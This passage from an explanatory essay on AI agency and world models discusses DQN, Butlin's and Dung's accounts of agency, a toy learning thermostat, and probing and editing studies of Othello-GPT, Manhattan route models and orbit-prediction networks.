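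Some evidence suggests that DQN does this work. Mnih and colleagues let it play Space Invaders for two hours, recorded the activity of its 512-unit layer, and made a map that placed similar patterns of activity close together. Screens that looked alike were usually neighbours, but so were some that looked different, when the network predicted similar scores from them. For example, the orange bunkers that shelter the player matter little near the end of a level, and the network grouped late screens together even though their bunkers differed. It also predicted high scores from both full screens of enemies and nearly empty ones, because clearing the last few enemies brings on a new screenful. When the researchers fed the network screens from a person's game, these fell into groups that overlapped with the groups from its own play.

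The Q-values also changed sensibly with events in the game. In one stretch of Pong, every move had a value of around 0.7 while the ball was still some way from DQN's paddle. When the paddle had to go up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because going down would have lost the point.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The output layer only adds up the activity of the 512 units using fixed weights, so training encourages the network to group screens by expected score, whether or not it represents bunkers or enemies. The map also shows only which patterns of activity occur together. Researchers would have to change a pattern and see whether the move changes as predicted to find out whether the pattern stands for something and contributes to the choice of move.

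Fodor's criterion doesn't favour learning, either. Winograd's hand-written rules let SHRDLU detect whether a typed line was a request for a red block, and no law of nature is about such requests. Enemies on an Atari screen are also easier to detect than shirts, because the console draws each one from a small set of fixed shapes that a programmer could list. The phrase "simple law" needs explaining too, since any device that reliably detects shirts is itself a physical object obeying laws. Fodor's argument gives a good reason to think that raw input calls for a kind of internal processing that a thermostat lacks, but no reason to think that this processing counts for more when training has produced it.

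### Why Dretske wanted learning

Fred Dretske did have such a reason. As Butlin presents Dretske's theory, a system's output is an action when an internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Dretske wanted to know whether the content of a state, what it is about, ever explains behaviour, since a state can cause a movement even when its content is irrelevant to why the movement happens.

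A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the bird pecks and the pellets taste good, learning connects that state to pecking, and does so because the state indicated pellets. Dretske was willing to say that the bird now believes there are red pellets in front of it, and that it pecks because of what it believes. His account doesn't depend on how many inputs the bird can receive.

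A thermostat also has a state that indicates cold and turns on the heat, but an engineer connected the two. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why a connection made by learning should count when one made by design or evolution does not. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds that answer unsatisfying. He also suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew, but he says a full defence would take more work, and then grants Dretske the requirement. It is therefore less secure than the rest of his theory.

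Trained networks appear to be both artificial and the product of learning. Dretske thought nothing could be both, and so concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible.

### The classifier, the player and the copy

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive, and his example is AlexNet, a network that became famous in 2012 for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives a photograph, gives each category a probability, and then receives the correct label. Training then adjusts its weights to make the right answer more likely next time. Some pattern of activity comes to indicate pandas, and it comes to produce the answer "panda" because it correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

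AlexNet is also a problem for the view that a large learned input space makes a system an agent. It takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so its nominal input space has about 10^362,500 members. That number has more than five times as many digits as the size of DQN's input space.

According to Butlin, AlexNet makes no use of the effects of its outputs. Its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and its training compares each answer only with that photograph's label. DQN receives a score instead of a correct answer, and its moves affect its next input. To do well over a whole game, it has to learn moves that score no points immediately but lead to situations where points are available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He holds that an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result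 of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value.

Both parts of this definition are necessary. A robot programmed to take the shortest way through a maze produces useful steps without having learned them. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best learns from rewards, but its choices never change its situation, so Butlin doesn't generally count it as an agent. He does count a program called R-Max, which learns what each action leads to, stores the results in lookup tables, and uses them to search several steps ahead. On this account, a system that relies on a lookup table can still be an agent if the table came about in the right way.

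Butlin's hardest case is a second network trained by supervised learning to copy what a trained DQN does in millions of recorded situations. The two networks may play identically, but Butlin says only the original is an agent. The consequences of moves shaped the original's training directly, but affected the copy's training only through how the examples came about.

This verdict is hard to apply to ordinary software copying. Transferring DQN's weights to another computer involves no learning, yet few people would say that the new machine lacks whatever agency the old one had. If DQN's learning history still counts when its weights are copied, it is unclear why it doesn't count when the second network is trained on DQN's recorded moves. Butlin could answer that reinforcement learning produced the copied weights, while imitation produced the second network's. That is a real difference, but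 it doesn't affect what either network will do next, so it may not matter to someone who cares about agency because it helps predict behaviour.

### A thermostat with ten numbers

Butlin's definition says nothing about size, and a very small device can meet it. Imagine a thermostat that distinguishes five temperatures (very cold, cold, right, warm and hot) and can turn the boiler on or off. It stores a Q-value for each combination, which makes ten numbers, all of them 0 to begin with. It usually makes the choice with the higher value and occasionally tries the other. The reward is 1 whenever the room reaches the right temperature and 0 otherwise. After each step it moves the old value halfway towards the new estimate, and a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent:

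new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best next *Q* − old *Q*)

One day the room is cold, the device happens to turn the boiler on, and the room reaches the right temperature. The value of "on when cold" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. Another day the room is very cold. The device turns the boiler on, but the room only warms to "cold", so the reward is 0. The value of "on when very cold" still rises, to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The device has begun to favour an action that earned no reward itself, because it led to a situation where a reward was available.

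By Butlin's definition, this thermostat is a minimal agent. An ordinary thermostat that follows the same five-line rule is not an agent, because an engineer wrote the rule. Anyone who finds this distinction absurd can treat it as an objection to the definition. But if we accept it, agency of this minimal kind does not require vast input and output spaces, because ten numbers are enough.

### Frozen policies and the choice of a frame

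Engineers often stop training a system once it plays well enough, which fixes its weights. Butlin holds that a DQN frozen this way is still an agent, since its moves still result from the right kind of learning. *Discovering Agents* implies the opposite, because under its test an agent would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects, and a frozen DQN would not.

The paper illustrates the test with a mouse standing between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and the floor is so icy that the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it heads left, its chance is 0.3. If the cheese is then moved so that it is on the left with a probability of 0.9, a mouse that can learn of the change will start heading left, and this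 makes it an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if someone widened the pipe.

If someone reversed DQN's joystick, so that "left" moved the paddle right, a frozen DQN would keep steering away from the ball in every game. Only the network together with its training process would pass the test.

The small thermostat does better on this test if it is still learning. If someone crosses its wires so that "on" shuts the boiler off, it will still select "on" the next time the room is cold. The room will then get very cold, and the value of "on" will drop from 0.5 to about 0.35. As that value keeps dropping and the device occasionally selects "off", the value of "off" will become the higher of the two. A device with ten adjustable numbers can therefore be an agent by this test, even though a frozen network with 1.7 million weights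 is not.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) suggest why such disagreements arise. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate within the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to inputs. Whether a system meets each requirement, they argue, depends on a prior choice, and a set of such choices makes up a reference frame. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change of output in response to input counts as adapting, but not if we regard the whole policy as one unchanging function. Similarly, we can describe even a broken thermostat that always heats the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so. We need some principle to exclude goals like that.

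This explains how Butlin and *Discovering Agents* can agree on every fact about a frozen DQN and still disagree about whether it is an agent. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. The answer can depend on the frame even if some frames are better than others, and they themselves suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. They also haven't yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim. If they are right, though, premise 3 of the argument for a difference in kind needs rewording, because no system, whatever its size, would be an agent except relative to a frame.

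### Five scales instead of one

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung proposes five dimensions on which systems can differ, rather than a single verdict. He mentions game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning in general. The table applies his descriptions to DQN and to the thermostat with ten numbers.

| Dimension | What it requires | DQN | Learning thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
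| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals helps to predict behaviour | Yes, in a minimal sense | Yes, in a minimal sense |
| Autonomy | Acts without prompting and relies on learning | Considerable | Some, though its designer chose the five temperatures |
| Efficacy | Affects the world without a person's help | Low, since its world is virtual | High, within one room |
| Planning | Has learned which steps lead to later rewards | Minimal | Minimal |
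| Intentionality | Has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | No | No |

On Dung's account, a more goal-directed system must represent outcomes and their value separately from the actions that lead to them. DQN learns only the values of moves, which psychologists would compare to habit. DQN and the thermostat are much alike in this respect, and the thermostat has more efficacy because it heats a real room. DQN's enormous input space gives it an advantage mainly in autonomy, since nobody had to tell it which features of the screen matter.

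A profile like those in the table is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't determine how much of which dimension a system needs to literally be an agent. Dung accepts this limitation because he doubts that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

### High scores from memory

All of this assumes that DQN succeeds because it responds to the screen. A program called the Brute shows that high scores alone don't establish this. In the original version of the Atari test environment, each game began in the same state and the same moves always had the same results. The Brute exploits this by recording every sequence of moves and screens it has tried, along with the points each one earned. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. The recorded screens add no information beyond the list of moves,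 because the game never varies.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with a simpler learner that adds up weighted, hand-designed visual features. They then added "sticky actions" to the games: at every step, the console had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table gives the average score in the original game, then with sticky actions.

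| Game | The Brute | Learner with hand-designed features | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

In the original games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. Earlier researchers, using a different procedure, had found that it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high score can therefore come from memorising one path through the 10^308 states rather than from skill across them.

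Sticky actions ruined the Brute's scores and barely affected DQN's. When the console sometimes ignores a command, no fixed sequence of moves works for long, so a player that keeps its score must be using its input to correct its course. The comparison therefore supports the view that DQN responds to what is on the screen, though it also shows that high scores in an unvarying game aren't good evidence of this. Learned features weren't essential, since the learner with hand-designed features held up nearly as well as DQN and outscored it in Asterix.

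The Brute is also awkward for Butlin's definition. It learns from reward and values early moves for the points they lead to later, so it has a good claim to be an agent in his sense. Anyone who finds that implausible may want to add to the definition that an agent must cope with small disturbances on the way to its goal.

### Six neurons and a tree

If DQN does respond to the screen, how much of the network does this take, and how much is left for deciding what to do? Cuccu and colleagues separated the two jobs. An encoder program turns each screen into a short code, and a tiny network uses the code to choose a move.

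The encoder starts with no stored images. It subtracts from each new screen whatever its stored images account for, and if enough remains, it stores the remainder as a new image. In Q\*bert, a game in which a creature hops around a pyramid of cubes, the first stored image was the background. Later ones showed lit cubes, the player's creature and an enemy. The code is a string of ones and zeros that records which stored images the current screen contains. The network that takes this code as input has between 6 and 18 neurons, depending on the game's controls, and an evolutionary procedure sets its weights by keeping variants that score well.

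On a selection of games, these players scored about as well as networks with a hundred times as many neurons, and occasionally better. But the count of six neurons excludes the encoder, which alone tells screens apart. The experiment suggests that most of a large network like DQN interprets the picture, and that the policy for playing is simple once the picture has been interpreted. This fits Fodor's view of where representation is needed. The encoder learned only to distinguish screens and never received the score, so reward need not shape the representations.

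The first stage doesn't always need to be learned, either. In *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution*, O'Connor, Nash and colleagues (2025) cut the input from 33,600 values to 15,625 with a fixed mathematical transform of the kind used to compress photographs. Their evolved player did better at Space Invaders than other evolved players that received the whole screen.

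Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, replaced the network with a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that ends in a move. Their method, VIPER, collects situations, records the move a trained network would make in each, and fits a tree to those moves. The tree then plays, VIPER records the network's move for each new situation the tree reaches, and the process repeats.

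VIPER concentrates on situations where a mistake would matter a lot, which it measures by the gap between the values of the best and worst moves. In DQN's game of Pong, while the Q-values of all moves were about 0.7, the gap was almost zero and a tree could safely get the move wrong. When the value of "down" fell to −0.9 and "up" stayed near 0.7, the gap was about 1.6, so a method like VIPER would train on that situation far more often.

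A decision tree with fewer than 1,000 branching points and endpoints played Atari Pong perfectly, but it received a description of the game's state instead of pixels, so someone had already located the ball for it. In a simplified version of Pong, the description was five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. Because the description was so small, Bastani and colleagues could check the tree mathematically. They found a situation in which it would miss the ball and showed that a slightly longer paddle would fix the problem.

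These trees are an actual case of Butlin's supervised copy. By his definition, the network that supplied the answers is an agent and the tree that learned to imitate it is not, though both play perfectly and the tree is the one whose play researchers can prove things about. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the questions that led a VIPER tree to a move, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. Replacing a network with a tree therefore doesn't show that the policy was trivial, but in Pong it does show that good play depends on only a few facts about the game, however many pixels display them.

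### Players that learn how the game works

DQN has no separate record of how a game works. Each Q-value combines what will happen after a move with how good that would be. If Breakout deducted points for every brick, the ball would bounce as before, but DQN's Q-values would be wrong throughout the game and DQN would have to relearn them.

Later programs learn a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. The best known is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). Its model compresses each image into an internal state and predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A second network learns to act by practising on sequences that the model simulates. With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games. Finding diamonds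 in the building game Minecraft takes a long series of preparatory steps, and DreamerV3 learned to do it without examples of human play.

A world model makes a system a better candidate for having beliefs. Dung adopts an account on which beliefs are informational states that are sufficiently independent of a system's motives, can combine with one another and with different motives, and change in response to new evidence. DQN's Q-values fail the first requirement. But a model that predicts where the ball will go could serve a player who wants to hit bricks or one who wants to avoid them. Dung thinks some present or near-future systems with world models could conceivably meet all three requirements.

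World models may also change the kind of agency a system has. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung objects that such a system only calculates which action has the best expected outcome. He thinks acting for reasons may also require a system to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and accept or reject them.

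Even on Butlin's more generous view, DreamerV3 is a borderline case. It uses its model in training, but when it plays, the second network picks each move without searching ahead. MuZero, a DeepMind program published in 2020, clearly meets the condition about search, because it uses a learned model to search ahead before it moves, in Atari games as well as in chess and Go.

The difference here comes from learning what the situations are, not from size. R-Max also searches ahead with a learned model, but it keeps that model in ordinary tables, which need a finite list of situations in advance. DreamerV3 learns the situations from images, so it can have a world model where nobody could supply that list.

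Hafner and colleagues also found that performance depended mostly on the model learning to reconstruct the images, and less on it learning to predict rewards. A system might therefore acquire much of its model of the world just by learning to predict its future inputs. It would then be a candidate for having beliefs even if it had never received a reward and met none of these tests for agency.

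## Sequence models trained on Othello games and taxi routes

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can acquire a model of the world just by learning to predict a sequence. They trained the network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no rewards, rules or pictures of a board. The experiment bears on whether such a network has beliefs.

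In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, but a list of moves records only where each disc was placed, so anyone using the list to find the legal moves has to work out the discs' current colours.

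*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that "world model" has no precise definition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that a network uses one when its computation passes through a simplified state of the world that is enough to determine its output. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn camera images into a position on a floor plan and steer by that. The simplified state must also not follow trivially from the data or the task. If Othello-GPT had received pictures of the board, finding a board inside it would tell us little. The rival hypothesis is that the network has only a large collection of rules of thumb that each cover a few cases.

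### Twenty million random games

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million computer-generated games of legal but otherwise random moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games between people. The network uses 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which start full. At each point in a game, it gives every token a probability of being the next move. On new games, the move rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

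Memorisation can't explain this. Players could fill 60 squares in 60! different orders, or about 8 × 10^81. Only a small fraction of these are legal, but Li and colleagues judged that there were still far too many to memorise. They also picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent. Some of the same boards can arise from other openings, but the network had not been trained on any sequence that began with the removed move.

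Tracking the board would be far more compact. The discs can be arranged in fewer than 10^30 ways, and all lists of moves that lead to the same arrangement, with the same player to move, allow the same next moves.

### Reading the board off the network

Each layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers for every move in a list. Li and colleagues trained probes, small models that extract a given fact from a network's internal states, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, or roughly one per board.

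A flexible enough probe might work out the disc colours itself from traces of the input moves. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. In the same layer, it misclassified 26.2 per cent of squares, compared with about 47 per cent for always answering "empty", because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The probe's further improvement on the trained network must come from what that network learned.

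These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong in every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this to the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule works for both if we label the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. With those labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. A failed probe may therefore show only that researchers chose the wrong labels.

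### Editing the board

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which a creature calls out legal moves in our Othello game and we find a grid of two sorts of seeds that matches the board. The grid might play no part in the calls, even though we would conclude from it that the creature was keeping track of the game and using that to choose its calls. To find out, we could swap a seed for one of the other sort and see whether the calls change.

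Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its computation, adjusted its internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and let the computation continue. They had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Half of the 2,000 test cases used boards that no legal game could reach, so those boards could not have appeared in its training.

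Nanda and colleagues got similar results with simple addition:

new state = old state + α × direction

The direction is the one the linear probe associates with "mine", "theirs" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit.

| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a colour, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
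| Change a colour by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are stronger evidence than any probe's accuracy because they show that the predictions depend on the represented board, which an accurate probe alone doesn't show. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that linear probes could read the board from a one-layer Othello network even though the network didn't use this information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer network did use it.

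Interventions can mislead too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm to any network if they allow an arbitrarily complicated translation between the two. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. An intervention is therefore more convincing when the translation is simple, as it is for the linear code that Nanda and colleagues found.

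Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven models learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

### Rules for particular squares

A person following a list of moves would update the board after each one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network like Othello-GPT would need a layer for each move to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it must work out the board another way.

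Part of the answer seems to be heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This makes sense because the new disc has often just captured that row. The rule doesn't need to check D4, a central square that is always occupied. But it can be wrong, since the move may have captured discs in another direction, and it is no use anywhere else on the board.

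Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each unit's activity. In one late layer, these questions explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced rule-like units with the fitted rules, but its performance fell sharply when they removed those units.

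Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. For each square, they silenced the units that respond to one pattern of discs making a move there legal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its former value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, against 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But silencing them usually had a much smaller effect, so the researchers concluded that the network must have other ways of predicting the move.

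One of those ways may bypass most of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board became correct. Late in a game, an empty square is quite likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that predicts empty squares would often work. But editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.11 errors per case. The network seems to use both the board representation and shortcuts.

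These findings mostly concern how the network's world model works, not whether it has one. The probes and edits show that the network represents the board and uses that representation. The heuristics help to explain how it fills in the board and gets from there to a move. Such local rules can still implement a world model, just as a hand-built adder does addition with one local rule for each column of digits.

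Every column of an adder follows the same exact rule, so an engineer can prove that it handles sums nobody has tried. There is no such guarantee for rules that cover particular squares and are only usually right. A comment on the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that such rules may be close to the best that a network with this architecture can do. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes somewhat more systematic rules, which check whether a given direction has a given number of discs to flip before a disc of the other colour. Researchers have also reported that language models do arithmetic with collections of heuristics.

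Averages can hide the gaps between such rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess networks with an adversary that chose legal sequences of moves to provoke an illegal one. None of the networks reliably made legal moves against this adversary, whatever their training data and method.

### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a street map to show how much an accurate network can get wrong. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them. Each sequence contains the two points, then compass directions such as "north" or "south-west", then an end-of-ride marker. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

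The researchers trained one network on shortest routes, one on "noisy" shortest routes, for which they varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks. Each network's top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. Linear probes recovered the current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases. When the first network was given new pairs of start and end points, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

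However, choosing legal next steps is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players simply fill the grid. A program that keeps no record of the game and picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A better test looks further ahead. Suppose that *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two histories, such as two routes driven so far, and that *L*(*s*) is the set of all continuations that a network accepts after history *s*. If the network has recovered the map, then:

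- when *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same state, *L*(*s*₁) = *L*(*s*₂);
- when they lead to different states, *L*(*s*₁) and *L*(*s*₂) differ in the same way as the truly possible continuations.

In Manhattan, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states but far more histories. The compression test checks the first condition. Vafa and colleagues chose two routes to the same state, had the network generate 30 continuations after one of them, and checked whether it gave every step a probability of at least 1 per cent after the other. A single step below that threshold counted as a failure. The distinction test checks the second condition. Some continuations are possible from one state but not from another, and the test's recall is the proportion of these that the network also treats as possible from the first state but not the second.

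The last three columns of the table show how many routes remained valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
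| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The networks trained on shortest routes learned to give directions without learning where the streets were, so they usually couldn't recover from a wrong turn.

The compression test is very strict. If a typical continuation has 50 steps, 30 continuations give a network 1,500 chances to fail. A network whose predictions were inconsistent at only one step in 2,000 would fail about half the time if its errors were independent, so a score of 50 per cent could come from a good map with a few errors.

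Vafa and colleagues checked this possibility by drawing the map that each network's routes implied. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets marked "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random. Yet this was the network that handled detours well, so a map can be incoherent in places and still be good enough for navigation.

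### Why one network recovered the board and another did not

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed, scoring 98 per cent for compression and 100 per cent for recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0 per cent for compression and 27 per cent for recall. When they replaced 10 per cent of each version's moves with other legal ones, 5 per cent of the championship version's games stayed legal, compared with 97 per cent for the random-game version.

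The two versions have the same structure and the same input and output spaces, and both produced legal games when no moves were forced. A network that learns over vast spaces can therefore form a world model but won't necessarily do so, and we can't tell from accurate output whether it has one.

The difference must lie in training. The championship version had far fewer games to learn from, which may explain part of its failure, but variety probably matters as well as quantity. Two of the Manhattan networks were the same size, and the one trained on random routes had less than three times as much data as the one trained on noisy shortest routes, yet its recall was 100 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the other. Experts avoid bad positions and taxis avoid pointless loops, so a network trained only on their games and routes rarely has to predict what happens next in such cases.

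The training method also affects the results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that Vafa and colleagues went through their Manhattan data only once. Its own networks went through the data six times, because performance generally hadn't settled after one pass. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the same benchmark from networks trained to predict several steps at once. We would expect this if the trouble comes from predicting only one step ahead, since two places can allow the same next turn but different turns after that. The original scores are therefore not a limit on what sequence prediction can achieve.

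### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force, which also accounts for things that Kepler's ellipses can't. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to report the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

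*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's answers for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. One sample gave *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and others gave different formulas that made no more sense. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

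Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned which were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these changes, the networks learned to fit ellipses.

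To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the record of past positions that the network could use. If **r** is a planet's position relative to the sun, *GM* measures the strength of the sun's gravity, and Δ*t* is a short time step, then

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*) Δ*t*² / |**r**(*t*)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the pull of gravity. A network given a long record of positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow it. A network given only the last few positions has to compute something like the third term, and Liu and colleagues report that such networks did represent the force.

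This shows that the failure isn't inherent in networks of this type. But the researchers chose the short record because they knew that the laws of motion depend only on the immediate past, and someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. They also gave every sun the same mass in their simplified orbits, while Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, which can't be worked out from two positions alone.

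Failing to learn Newton's law also doesn't show that a network has no beliefs about planets. Kepler had many without knowing the law. An ellipse is a model of an orbit, though not of its cause. The more damaging finding is that the formula for the force changed from sample to sample, which suggests that the network had no single account of force.

### One board and one use

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board has two features of a belief. It can be false, as it is when a researcher edits it, and the network's predictions then follow the false board. A belief must also combine with different aims, but the evidence for this is weaker because Othello-GPT uses its board only to predict moves. SHRDLU, by contrast, used its hand-written model to find blocks, plan movements and answer questions.

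In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello networks readily use the board when learning a new task. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on 100 labelled lists of moves. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to other lists that lead to the same board, and should not systematically give the same label to different boards. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), a network of Othello-GPT's type scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so having learned to predict Othello moves gave no advantage.

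The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to predict the whole board, it often predicted the wrong one, but with exactly the right legal moves, because it had kept as much information about the board as its original task required.

This test measures what a network learns next, so it doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. But it does make the representation look more like part of a skill than a general-purpose belief. A person who knows where the discs are can use that knowledge to choose a move, count the discs or describe the game.

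Othello-GPT also has the problem that Dennett raised about the thermostat, whose control box could regulate a water tank equally well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as a possible case of understanding, but its account needs a convention that assigns each token to a square. The network has no contact with a board. If the tokens stood for plots of land that changed hands by the same rules, the network would make the same predictions, and its internal states would describe who owned the land just as accurately.

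## What large language models store and what they compute

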